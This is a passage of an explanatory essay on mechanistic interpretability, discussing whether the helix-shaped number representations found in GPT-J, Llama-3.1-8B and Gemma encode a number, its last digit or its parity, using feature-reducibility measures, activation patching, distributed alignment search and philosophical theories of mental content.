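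Even after someone has settled which relations count, a symmetrical shape can match its variable in several ways. On an ideal helix, replacing every number n with 99 − n leaves all the distances unchanged, so we can't tell from the distances whether a point represents 37 or 62. On the circle of period 10 alone, twenty labellings give the same distances. If the steps between small numbers differed in length from the steps between large numbers, this ambiguity would disappear for the whole curve.

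Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested how well the relations between neurons identify what each one stands for. He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output neuron per digit, then shuffled the output neurons and tried to work out which was which using only the similarities between their incoming weights. For each test network, he compared all 3,628,800 orderings and chose the one whose similarities best matched the average of five reference networks.

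The method identified every output neuron in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38%, against 10% for guessing, although both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. With only two output neurons, the method did no better than chance, because swapping the labels of two points doesn't change the similarity between them. Its advantage over guessing grew with the number of neurons included.

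This result is evidence against the worry that structure is always too loose to identify anything. It also held when the reference networks had a different number of hidden neurons or layers from the test networks. A separate decoder used the weights of networks with dropout to classify whether they had learned digits or clothing, and was right 99.8% of the time, so at least one realistic alternative has a recognisably different structure.

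But the experiment doesn't answer Newman's objection. The relations located each neuron in a pattern, but the labels came from the five reference networks, whose output neurons Lässig already knew. Lässig argues that his decoders discover structure instead of imposing it, and that a decoder trained on many kinds of network might infer the context as well. He may be right about the pattern, but a reference labelled "images that people call 7" would fit just as well as one labelled "the digit 7", because both labels apply to the same outputs and so have the same relations to the rest.

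The same would happen if we used a labelled helix from one model to find the activation for 37 in another, because the label "37" specifies a size, a parity and a last digit together.

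## Is the helix one variable or several?

The proposed interpretations of the helix conflict only if it encodes a single variable. GPT-J's activation for 37 might instead contain several codes, perhaps one for size, one for parity and one for the last digit, and each interpretation would then be partly right. To decide this, we need a rule for when a group of directions counts as one feature rather than several. Engels and colleagues proposed one based on how a feature's values are distributed.

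### When a feature splits

By their definition, a multidimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates gives two groups, a and b, that meet one of two conditions.

The first condition is that a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b). Engels and colleagues give the example of latitude and longitude. Place names usually carry both, but if knowing one tells you nothing about the other, there is little reason to treat them as one feature. (In real text this is doubtful, because people mostly write about places on land.)

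The second condition is that the feature is a mixture of parts that do not occur together. For some inputs, b stays fixed at one value, so these inputs lie in a lower-dimensional slice and the others lie outside it. A code with a separate direction for each breed of dog meets this condition, because for a poodle one direction is active and the rest are zero. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes either condition hold.

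Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

the smallest mutual information between a and b under any rotation. It is zero if the feature splits perfectly. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fit inside one thin strip. For a direction v and an offset c, it counts the inputs for which |v·f + c| is less than ε times the typical (root-mean-square) size of v·f + c, then takes the v and c that give the highest count. They set ε to 0.1.

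The circle of weekdays in GPT-2 has a separability index of 0.95 bits and an ε-mixture index of 0.475. Neither number means much alone, but on a score that combines the two measures, the circles for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups of directions.

### Prism and antiprism

Suppose that the numbers from 0 to 99 are equally likely and that the activations follow the helix formula exactly. Each parity occurs in half the numbers, each remainder after division by 5 in a fifth, and each combination of the two in a tenth, so parity and remainder are independent. The column of period 2 and the circle of period 5 together form a pentagonal prism, like the one Bai and colleagues found. This prism is reducible, so it consists of two features under Engels and colleagues' definition.

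The column of period 2 and the circle of period 10 are uncorrelated, because the product of two waves with different periods averages to zero over the hundred numbers. But they are not independent, because the position on the circle determines the number's parity, which is one full bit of information. For example, a position at 0.7 of a turn means that the number ends in 7 and is therefore odd.

Rotating the coordinates doesn't help. These two components place the ten last digits at the corners of a pentagonal antiprism, a prism with its top twisted by 36 degrees. If the corners split into independent parts, one part would have two values and the other five, so we could match the corners in five pairs, each separated by the same displacement. The displacement would have to be the same on the circle of period 10 too, and no displacement along a circle's plane joins more than two pairs of its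 points. (A prism does allow five such pairs, such as 2 and 7, because the members of each pair share a position on the circle of period 5.)

The same argument applies to the other combinations that include the circle of period 10 or 100, as long as the other component repeats some of the circle's information.

| Parts of the code, with 0 to 99 equally likely | Shared information | Do they split? |
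|---|---|---|
| Period 2 and period 5 | 0 bits | yes |
| Period 2 and period 10 | 1 bit | no |
| Period 5 and period 10 | 2.32 bits | no |
| Period 10 and period 100 | 3.32 bits | no |
| A circle for the units digit and one for the tens digit | 0 bits | yes |

The last row is Levy and Geva's account. The tens and units digits are independent, so their code would consist of two features, while the four-period helix is a single feature. The difference arises because the circle of period 100, unlike the tens circle, separates 30 from 37 and so depends on the units digit.

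However, irreducibility doesn't determine which variable the helix encodes. The helix takes a hundred different values, which fits "the number itself" and "n mod 100" equally well. The irreducibility result also depends on which columns a researcher includes, since leaving out the period-10 circle and all longer periods splits one feature into two.

The mixture condition is less useful here. Applied literally to a finite set of points, it makes every feature a mixture, because a line through any two points is a lower-dimensional slice that contains some of the inputs. The ε-mixture index avoids this by measuring how close a feature is to being a mixture. On an ideal circle of period 10, the best strip contains three of the ten points, so the index is 0.3, lower than for the weekdays.

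### How often each number occurs

These calculations assumed that all the numbers are equally likely, as they are in most experiments. Engels and colleagues instead define a feature's distribution by the text the model receives. For a feature that gives the value of a whole number, that distribution is how often each whole number occurs in the text.

In real text, some numbers are much more common than others. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the 100-million-word British National Corpus. Small numbers were more common than large ones, and round numbers were more common than other numbers of similar size. *On Round Numbers* (2010) reports the same two patterns in Dutch, English, German and French. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), the text used to train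 language models is similarly skewed towards round numbers, common dates and small integers.

Parity and n mod 5 are dependent when round numbers are especially common. Suppose numbers ending in 0 are three times as common as those ending in any other digit. Then a quarter of all numbers are even and leave remainder 0 when divided by 5, whereas independence would predict 19%. The prism is therefore no longer separable under the strict definition. But the mutual information between parity and the remainder is only 0.04 bits, and it would be only 0.16 bits if numbers ending in 0 were ten times as common. The separability index is a better guide than the strict definition here, because by that measure the prism is still very nearly separable.

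The units and tens digits could also be dependent. *Rounding and magnitude*, a study of two large corpora, found that round numbers are especially over-represented among larger numbers. If this holds below 100, a final 0 is more likely after an 8 than after a 1, so the two digit circles don't separate exactly either.

It seems odd for the answer to depend on the text. GPT-J could have the same points on the helix and use them in the same way, and we would still count one feature or two depending on how many round numbers people write. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based".

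Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on interventions. Roughly, a group of directions represents the input to a task if replacing its values in one run with those from another always produces the second run's answer. The group is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular groups that can each do this alone, and if running the later layers on the two parts separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running them together. By this definition, parity and n mod 5 are not two features in a task that requires the last digit, because swapping parity alone can't transfer the whole digit. In a task that only requires telling whether a number is odd, a parity direction might be enough. They didn't adopt this definition because it requires a specific set of prompts, and for numbers the choice of prompts would partly determine whether the helix counts as one variable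 or several.

### Whose shape is it?

Kumar and colleagues approached the problem by asking whether a shape belongs to the variable that a researcher was looking for or to a related one. They divided the usual claim that a model "encodes" something into four parts and tested each on the same activations:

1. Is the variable decodable from the activations?
2. Do the activations form a particular shape?
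3. Does the variable own the shape, or does it inherit it from related variables?
4. Does the model's answer depend on the shape?

The study used two-digit arithmetic problems that GPT-J and the two other models answered correctly, and read the activations at the final "=" sign. The results therefore concern the position where a model assembles its answer, where activations may differ from those at the tokens for the input numbers. Each test case combined one model, one task, one of five layers, one variable and one of three ways of preparing the activations, such as rescaling them all to the same length.

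Almost every variable passed the first test, which also supplied the directions used in the later tests. Along these directions, the average activations for a variable's values differed by more than expected by chance.

The second test compared six shapes, including a line, a circle, a helix, a torus and a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes steadily), against a smooth curve with no waves. Each shape's score, called its evidence, was the probability of the activations given the shape, averaged over the ways of placing the shape among them. The averaging penalises shapes that are more flexible than necessary. Of the 1,457 cases with a shape fit, the ribbon scored highest in 1,208 and the torus in 230.

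A torus combines two circles, but its success isn't evidence of two variables. If the circles have periods 10 and 5, the ten last digits trace a single closed curve on the torus, which goes round the first circle once while it goes round the second twice. The set of candidate shapes was also limited. Its helix had only one period, so the ribbon was never compared with Kantamneni and Tegmark's four-period helix. The torus could combine the strongest period only with its half, double or triple, or combine two of those, so when the strongest period was 10, no candidate included the period-2 parity wave.

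The third test is the most relevant to the helix. Before any experiment, Kumar and colleagues listed the variables that arithmetic ties to each target. For the tens column in addition, which is the sum of the two tens digits, the related variables are those two digits. They projected the directions for the related variables out of the activations and fitted the shape again. If g is the logarithm of the shape's evidence minus that of the smooth curve before the removal, and g′ is the same quantity afterwards, the verdict depends on

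Δ = g − g′.

The shape comes from the variable itself if Δ is negative, meaning that the shape is clearer once the related variables are removed. Otherwise, the shape comes from the related variables.

The tens column in GPT-J's layer 20 is an example of ownership. Its shape was a ribbon with g = 29,580. Removing the two tens digits took away 70% of the variance, but g′ was 55,758, so Δ was −26,178. Part of these activations follows the column sum itself, not just the digits that produce it.

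That was unusual. Of 1,330 verdicts, 253 (19%) were "owned" and 1,077 (81%) were "inherited".

| Kind of variable | Verdicts | Owned | Passed all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or smaller operand, or the difference | 252 | 108 | 10 |
| Column sums, with or without the carry | 331 | 79 | 14 |
| Digits of the operands | 298 | 33 | 2 |
| Operands | 124 | 25 | 17 |
| Partial products | 98 | 5 | 3 |
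| The sum of the two numbers | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Digits of the answer | 129 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries | 88 | 0 | 0 |

### What "inherited" means

The 81% shouldn't be read as the share of shapes that are illusions, partly because the rule is strict. A shape counts as inherited if the removal leaves it untouched, or if it loses a little evidence but still fits far better than the smooth curve. Kumar and colleagues also kept the noise level fixed when they refitted the shapes, so shrinking the activations probably tends to reduce the evidence by itself. But they found that, among the quantities most central to written arithmetic, the removal took away about as much variance for owned shapes (85%) as for inherited ones (89%), so the amount removed doesn't explain which verdict a shape received.

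A more basic reason is that a function of another variable will usually come out as inherited. The average activation for numbers ending in 7 is a weighted average of the activations for 7, 17, 27 and so on, so its direction lies in the space spanned by the averages for individual numbers. Removing everything related to the number therefore also removes the last digit, except for any directions that the first test discarded as noise. The last digit of a product came out as inherited in all 30 of its verdicts for the same reason, since it depends only on the product of the two units digits.

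The reverse comparison is more informative. Each operand's list contains its two digits, so the test checks whether the number has a shape beyond what its digits supply. The shape belonged to the operand itself in 25 of 124 verdicts, and 17 of those passed all four tests. This is modest evidence that, in some layers, the code for a number is more than a tens code added to a units code.

The verdicts also depend on which variables are on the list. If a related variable is missing, its shape can be wrongly attributed to the target. This may be why the first row of the table has so many owned shapes. Written addition doesn't use the larger of two numbers, and its list contains only the operands, not their sum. The models presumably represent the sum at the "=" sign, and it tends to grow with the larger operand.

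Kumar and colleagues list no relatives for parity, so they reach no verdict on it. If they had listed the last digit, parity would almost certainly have been classified as inherited, because the average for odd numbers is a combination of the averages for numbers ending in 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

A better experiment would do the opposite and list parity and n mod 5 as relatives of the last digit. If the digits form a prism, each digit's average is a parity part plus a remainder part, and removing both would leave nothing. If the activations also contain a circle of period 10, that circle would remain, since it lies in directions nearly perpendicular to those parts. Looking at what is left would be more useful here than a verdict of "owned" or "inherited", because there might still be less evidence for the remaining circle than for the original shape.

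Another limit is that the removal is linear. If a researcher deletes the waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 from the helix, the linear component still gives 37 its own position, so a flexible classifier could work out that the number ends in 7. Researchers can check for such leftovers by training new classifiers on what remains. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) removed one direction that predicts whether a word takes "a" or "an", then ran this check. Neither a linear classifier nor a small neural network did noticeably better than chance in any of three models. But a choice between two forms is a much simpler variable than a number, and the helix formula gives reason to expect a different result for numbers.

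### Owned shapes affect the answer no more often

For the fourth test, Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of the activation along the shape's directions with its average, did the same for random groups of directions, and compared the effects. They counted a shape as active if the model's score for the correct answer differed by at least 0.5 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). Removing all the directions from the first test lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Removing only the shape's directions (at most five) lowered it by 7.7 points.

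41% of the owned shapes were active, compared with 42% of the inherited ones. In the deepest layers tested, inherited shapes were active more often than owned ones. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests, and they came from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and variable. They represent fewer than 46 separate findings because the same variable recurs across layers and methods of preparation.

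The similar rates make sense if "inherited" mostly means that a variable shares its directions with others. The shape for the last digit of a product was inherited, yet removing it lowered the correct answer's score by an average of 0.78 logits in GPT-J and 0.82 in Pythia. The model's answer depended on those directions, whichever related variable we name them after.

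## What do interventions on the activations settle?

If a researcher changes one part of an activation and the model's answer stays the same, the model probably doesn't rely on that part, however clear its geometric structure is.

In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B that the time from January 13 to March 13 is the same as the time from May 13 to another date, and tested whether it could name the month. A model could add the gap between January and March to May, or add the gap between January and May to March. Both methods give July. For each pair of months, the researchers isolated the part of the last token's activation that depends on the two months jointly, beyond what each contributes alone. This part varied with the gap between the two months for every pair. But deleting the part for January and March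 around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, while deleting the part for January and May made little difference at any layer. Llama therefore seems to use the gap between January and March to find the answer.

The helix is a harder case because its rival descriptions all concern a single number, so replacing that number with another changes all the variables they propose at once.

### Patching a fitted curve

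Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether GPT-J relies on the helix they had fitted. Suppose GPT-J is working on 64 + 5. At one layer, they would replace the activation on the token 64 with the point that the helix formula gives for 37, and let the run continue. If GPT-J uses what the helix captures, the logit for 42 should rise. Their measure was

LD = logit of the new answer with the patch − logit of the same answer without it,

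averaged over 100 pairs of problems that GPT-J answers correctly.

They compared the helix with the real activation for 37, which sets a rough ceiling, and with three other approximations. One kept the circles but dropped the linear component. Another kept only the real activation's position along nine principal components. The third was a polynomial in the number with powers up to nine. The table gives the largest LD at any layer for each of six tasks.

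| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

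For addition, the helix reproduces 86% of the effect of the real activation, and the principal components reproduce 74%. The principal components capture as much of the variation as any nine directions can, so the helix must preserve something that matters for addition but accounts for less of the variation.

The polynomial's low score of 37% is the most useful result for choosing between ascriptions. A polynomial of degree nine has at most eight turning points, so it can follow a number's size on an even or logarithmic scale, but not a wave that repeats ten times between 0 and 99. The low score therefore counts strongly against the idea that GPT-J adds with a smooth code for size alone. A separate calculation also counts against this idea. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below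 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

The experiment does much less to distinguish between the other candidate variables. Replacing 64 with 37 changes the parity, the last digit, the remainder after division by 5 and the size all at once. The result supports the claim that the helix's components together preserve most of what GPT-J needs for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark take it to suggest something stronger, that they have found the right "variables" for addition. Adding the linear component to the circles makes little difference, so the result also doesn't favour the number n itself over n mod 100.

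The helix does worse than the principal components on three tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number activations may contain further structure that the helix doesn't capture. The polynomial matches the helix on division by 5, perhaps because the rounded quotient depends more on the number's size than on its last digit.

The row for a mod 2 is weak evidence about parity. The polynomial can hardly represent parity, yet it achieves 0.88 out of 0.98. There are only two possible answers, so even a patch that only erased the old number's parity would probably raise the logit of the other answer.

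Some controls make the addition result more convincing. The helix still beat the principal components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the patch had no useful effect. This is evidence against arbitrary codes, such as a helix that follows the alphabetical order of number names. Deleting the helix's directions harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole activation on that token.

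Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the answer, a + b. At some layers, it models GPT-J's activations at the last token better than 27 principal components do. They propose that GPT-J adds by turning each circle of the helix like the hand of a clock. On the circle of period 10, 37 is at 0.7 of a turn and 5 is at 0.5. These add up to 1.2 turns, the position for an answer ending in 2. They could not isolate the step in which GPT-J performs this rotation. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

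### Searching for a causal subspace

Patching a fitted curve requires a formula for the curve. Distributed alignment search instead starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a model follows and looks for the directions that encode one of the algorithm's variables.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model answers "what month is two months after April?" by adding an offset to a starting month. The researcher picks a second prompt, such as "what month is six months after October?", and swaps part of its activation into the run on the first prompt:

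h′ = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁).

h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two runs at the same layer and token. R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying an activation by Rᵀ gives its k coordinates along these vectors. The bracket is the difference between the two runs' coordinates, and multiplying by R converts that difference into a change in the activation. h′ has the second run's values along the k vectors and the first run's values in all directions perpendicular to these.

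If these directions carry the starting month, the swap should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. The search adjusts R over thousands of prompt pairs to make the predicted answers as likely as possible, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The researcher then tests R on new pairs. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy, and a set of directions with a high score is called a causal subspace.

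The search can only distinguish variables that predict different answers, so any subspace gets the same score for the last digit as for the pair of parity and n mod 5.

Swapping only parity or only n mod 5 can be more informative than swapping both. If a researcher replaces the parity of 27 with that of 38 and leaves everything else unchanged, the result should be an even number with remainder 2 when divided by 5, which ends in 2. Swapping the whole last digit would give a number ending in 8. If swapping a subspace reliably produced the 2, that would show that an intervention can change parity separately from n mod 5.

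### Months as sums in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* ran this search on Llama-3.1-8B for questions about months, weekdays and hours, and for plain addition. On month questions, swapping the starting month worked 93% of the time and swapping the offset worked 98% of the time just before the neurons of layer 18, at the last token. Swapping the answer just after those neurons worked 85% of the time. Weekday and hour questions scored at least 94% at the same points. Layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

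The search alone doesn't show whether the result of this step is a month or a number, since August plus six could be February or 14. In a test of this, patching the state for "6 + 8 =" into a month question tended to make Llama answer February. With patches like this, Llama gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar and clock tasks, and for months it did about as well as it does without patching.

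In the opposite direction, patching from month questions into addition problems produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but patching them gave different numbers. Even when Llama had answered the month question wrongly, as with "twenty months after October", the patched state gave the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. So Llama often does the addition correctly and then fails to turn the sum into a month.

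This rules out the idea that Llama adds six months by moving halfway round the circle on which it places the months. Probes could not reliably find the circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the inputs. The state after layer 18 encodes a sum rather than a place in the calendar. It can't encode only the sum's last digit, because then Llama would have no way to prefer 14 to 4 or 24.

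The patching leaves open whether the state encodes the sum itself or the sum mod 100, since the state for 14 sometimes produces 114. The periods the researchers found, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, would lead to this confusion. The smallest number divisible by all of them is 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, whereas 14 and 64 differ on the circle of period 20. If later layers relied on a strong linear component for size, they should rarely confuse 14 with 114. Later layers apparently treat the patched state in an addition problem more like n mod 100 than like a size.

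The weekday results are less consistent. Patching between weekdays and addition worked best when the researchers counted Monday as 5, but steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They had no good explanation for the difference. The two numberings may be compatible if only the last digit matters, because counting on from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10 and the following Monday 12. For weekdays, the researchers steered only the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, which determine only the last digit. The state in weekday questions may therefore specify less about the sum than the state in month questions.

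### Twenty-eight neurons

*Arithmetic in the Wild* also identified the neurons that produce the sum. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, have vectors that lie largely within the causal subspace for sums. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%.

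The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum grows, and each group writes to the Fourier feature of the same period. Two neurons handle period 2, one mainly for odd sums and the other for even sums. Switching off only these two moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

This is decent evidence against ten separate digit units at this layer, since each would mix five periods equally. It also shows that parity has some effect, though losing the period-2 wave would blur a code for the last digit in the same way. The researchers chose the cutoff for including neurons by eye and think they missed some with long periods.

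To test whether the circles control the answer, the researchers steered the state along them. For each period, they measured the state's distance r from the centre of the circle and moved the state to the angle for a different sum. For "four months after March", for instance, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should produce June instead of July. Averaged over many questions, this worked well, but only when they moved the state to 10r from the centre. Results also varied by question, with steering mostly failing on "three months after January" and mostly succeeding on "seven months after January".

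The output changes in the predicted direction, which shows that later layers respond to the circles. The need for a tenfold change suggests that they also respond to something else that still carries the original sum. The researchers allow for this, and Goodfire, where several of them work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason. Llama also never produces a state ten times as far out as normal by itself, so the effect of such a state may not reflect what the circles do at their normal size.

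### The digit now and the next digit

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found that the circles matter much less in another model, Google's multimodal Gemma 4 12B. They tested it on addition and subtraction problems with answers from 0 to 99. At layer 43 of 48, just before the model starts its answer, they found causal subspaces of 22 directions. Swapping these directions changed the whole answer as predicted 69% to 86% of the time, depending on the task.

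The researchers then ordered the directions by how closely they aligned with Fourier features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 11 best-aligned directions of a smaller causal subspace produced 84% of its effect. In Gemma, the 11 best-aligned directions produced 23%, the other 11 produced 7%, and the full effect appeared only when the researchers swapped all 22 together. Moving the Fourier features directly gave the intended answer 52% of the time in Llama and about 5% of the time, close to chance, in Gemma.

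Gemma has a visible circle of period 10 for the answer by layer 38. From the geometry alone, a researcher would probably have explained both models the same way. The interventions rule out that Gemma's answer at this point depends mainly on the Fourier features. They don't rule out the number, its digits or n mod 100 as the encoded variable, because any of these could be encoded along other directions.

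The difference may come partly from how the two models write numbers. Llama writes a number below 1,000 as a single token, while Gemma writes it digit by digit. Just before Gemma writes 52, it has to predict the 5, and circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 don't help with the tens digit.

Juan and colleagues separated the digit that Gemma is about to write from the rest of the answer. To choose a token, the model compares its final activation with a stored vector for each token. The differences between the vectors for the ten digits span nine dimensions. The researchers split each causal subspace into nine directions, which contain all its overlap with those dimensions, and 13 directions perpendicular to those dimensions. A change along the 13 perpendicular directions can't directly favour one digit over another.

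The nine digit directions largely control the next token. Changing only these directions made Gemma write the new first digit with a probability of 95%, compared with 14% for changing only the hidden directions. The hidden directions affect what comes after that token. In one type of trial, the digit directions came from a problem whose answer was 52 and the hidden directions from one whose answer was 57. Gemma answered 57 in 69% of these trials. When the hidden directions came from an unrelated number instead, it gave the 57-type answer 9% of the time. In a separate test that supplied the shared first digit, the second digit followed the hidden directions 78% of the time.

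This excludes the view that the causal subspace encodes only the digit about to appear. Juan and colleagues conclude that the hidden directions store the whole number while the model writes it out, but their swaps support a narrower claim. When they combined the digit directions from 52 with the hidden directions from 67, Gemma wrote 57 about half the time. The 7 came from the hidden directions, but the 6 had no visible effect on the answer, so the hidden directions might encode only the units digit.

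Other evidence suggests that the hidden directions contain more than the units digit. After aligning them across text and image problems, the researchers could identify an unseen answer among 20 candidates 75.5% of the time. If the candidates are a random selection from 0 to 99, a code for the units digit alone would identify about 45%, because some candidates would share a last digit. But this test, like a probe, shows only what someone can recover from the activations, while the swaps show what the next step uses. Gemma needs only the units digit for that step. The encoded variable could therefore be the number or the units digit, depending on whether we define it by what the state contains or by what the model uses.

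### A design for setting two circles against each other

In the studies of the helix and of Llama's circles, the interventions changed several components at once to replace one number with another. Changing a single component could create a state that no number produces, and so distinguish between descriptions that agree on every number. The experiment below is a proposal, not a result from these studies.

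GPT-J receives 27 + 5, and the correct answer is 32. At an early layer, the researcher changes only the period-10 component of the activation on 27 to its value for 23. In the helix formula, the two numbers have the same period-10 cosine, −0.31, but the sine is −0.95 for 27 and 0.95 for 23. The edit therefore adds 1.90 times the column of C for the period-10 sine.

| Component | Value for 27 | Value for 23 | Value after the edit |
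|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| Period 2 | odd | odd | odd |
| Period 5 | 0.4 of a turn | 0.6 of a turn | 0.4 of a turn |
| Period 10 | 0.7 of a turn | 0.3 of a turn | 0.3 of a turn |
| Period 100 | 0.27 of a turn | 0.23 of a turn | 0.27 of a turn |

After the edit, the activation is at the position for numbers ending in 3 on the period-10 circle. All such numbers leave remainder 3 when divided by 5, but on the period-5 circle the activation is still at the position for remainder 2, so no whole number fits both. The parity component causes no conflict, since 23 and 27 are both odd.

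GPT-J's answer depends on how its later layers compute the last digit. If they use only the period-10 circle, they should treat the number as ending in 3. The linear component and the longest circle still indicate a size of about 27, and the nearest number ending in 3 is 23, so GPT-J should answer 28. If the later layers instead use parity and the period-5 circle, the answer should remain 32.

A third possibility is that the model combines the circles. Suppose it scores each digit by adding the waves of periods 10, 5 and 2, weighted as in a pure digit unit. Before the edit, 7 scores highest by a wide margin. After the edit, 3 scores 0.46, 2 scores 0.36 and 1 scores 0.32. The answer would probably still be 28, though with less confidence, so an answer of 28 wouldn't show that the model doesn't use the period-5 circle.

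Moving the period-10 component from 27 to 22 would help to separate these cases. The new value agrees with the period-5 circle, because 22 and 27 both leave remainder 2 when divided by 5, but it conflicts with parity. Later layers that use only the period-10 circle should then give an answer ending in 7, while layers that use only parity and the period-5 circle should still give 32. With the equal weights, the digits 1 and 3 score 0.42 and the digit 2 scores 0.40, so the answer would end in 6 or 8. The margin is small, and different weights would change the prediction.

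Such an experiment could show which circles later layers use, but more than one description of what each circle encodes would still fit. If GPT-J answered 28, "ends in 3" and "odd, with remainder 3" would both still describe the position at 0.3 of a turn. The edited activation would also be unlike any that occurred in GPT-J's training, so the response might be weak evidence of how GPT-J handles ordinary numbers.

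### A swap can work through a route the model doesn't use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) showed that swapping directions can also mislead when the answer changes exactly as predicted. This applies directly to distributed alignment search, which looks for whatever directions change the answer in the predicted way.

As a simplified example, suppose that the activation's value along direction u is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers, but no later layer responds to it. The value along direction w is 0 for every number, but raising it would make later layers switch to an odd answer. Swapping the values between two runs has no effect along u, because later layers don't respond to it, or along w, because both runs have the same value there.

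The diagonal direction (u + w)/√2 lies halfway between them. The even number has coordinate 0 along it, and the odd number has coordinate 1/√2. Replacing the even number's coordinate with the odd number's adds (u + w)/2 to the even number's activation, which raises its coordinate along w to 0.5. Later layers respond to w, so the answer becomes odd. The diagonal looks like a causal subspace for parity, although the model's normal calculation uses neither u nor w and may get parity from somewhere else. Testing on new numbers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the swap would work for them too.

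Kantamneni and Tegmark's patch is less vulnerable to this error than the causal subspaces in Llama and Gemma, since it replaces the activation with a point close to one that GPT-J produces for an actual number. For Llama, switching off the 28 neurons provides some independent support, because it disrupts their normal contribution instead of adding something new.

### A flexible enough map can fit any algorithm

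Distributed alignment search assumes that a variable lies along a set of straight directions. Curved coordinates could capture a variable that a model stores in a more complicated way. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, coordinates of unlimited complexity can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, the task was to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. Language models with random parameters couldn't do this at all, yet the paper reports perfect interchange intervention accuracy on them.

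The reason is similar to why a lookup table can recover any variable. If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify both inputs, compute the answer the proposed algorithm would give after the swap, and return an activation that leads to that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the model. Such a map could match GPT-J to an algorithm that adds numbers by consulting an alphabetical list of their names.

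Limiting the map to straight directions prevents this, but the limit is an assumption about how models store variables, much like the choice of a linear probe. It can still be useful, because a restricted map can fail. Juan and colleagues found that a causal subspace learned from text problems or from image problems had only 53% of the expected effect when applied to the other kind. Allowing one rotation and one change of scale raised this to 91%, and allowing any linear map raised it only to 96%. Random rotations had almost no effect. The rotation therefore seems to capture a real correspondence between the two kinds of problem. But a rotation that carries the state for 52 from text to images also carries its parity, last digit and size.

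## Can a theory of content pick out one variable?

Interventions can show which parts of an activation the later layers use, but they can't distinguish between some rival descriptions, such as "ends in 7" and "odd, with remainder 2 when divided by 5". Philosophers who work on the disjunction problem have proposed further facts that might settle what a state is about. Fodor looked at how some causal links depend on others. Dretske, Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan looked at what a state is for, and Nicholas Shea looks at what explains a system's success at its tasks. Researchers can look for all these kinds of facts in a language model.

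### Links that depend on other links

Fodor's theory, known as asymmetric dependence, starts from the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses. A cow on a dark night sets off the woman's "horse" state only because horses do, but horses would set it off even if cows never did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the theory out, a state means X if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
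2. If anything that is not an X also causes the state, it does so only because Xs do, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a fact about how the links arose.

The condition about the present moment excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivate at a bell only because food made them salivate earlier. Nobody would call their salivation a thought about food.

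On Fodor's theory, the position at 0.7 of a turn on an ideal circle of period 10 can't mean the number 7, because 17, 27 and so on also lead there and would do so even if 7 didn't. GPT-J looks up each number token in its own row of a table, so an engineer could change the row for 7 without moving 17. The position can't mean "odd" either, because 39 is odd and leads elsewhere. "Ends in 7" meets all three conditions, since only numbers ending in 7 lead to the position.

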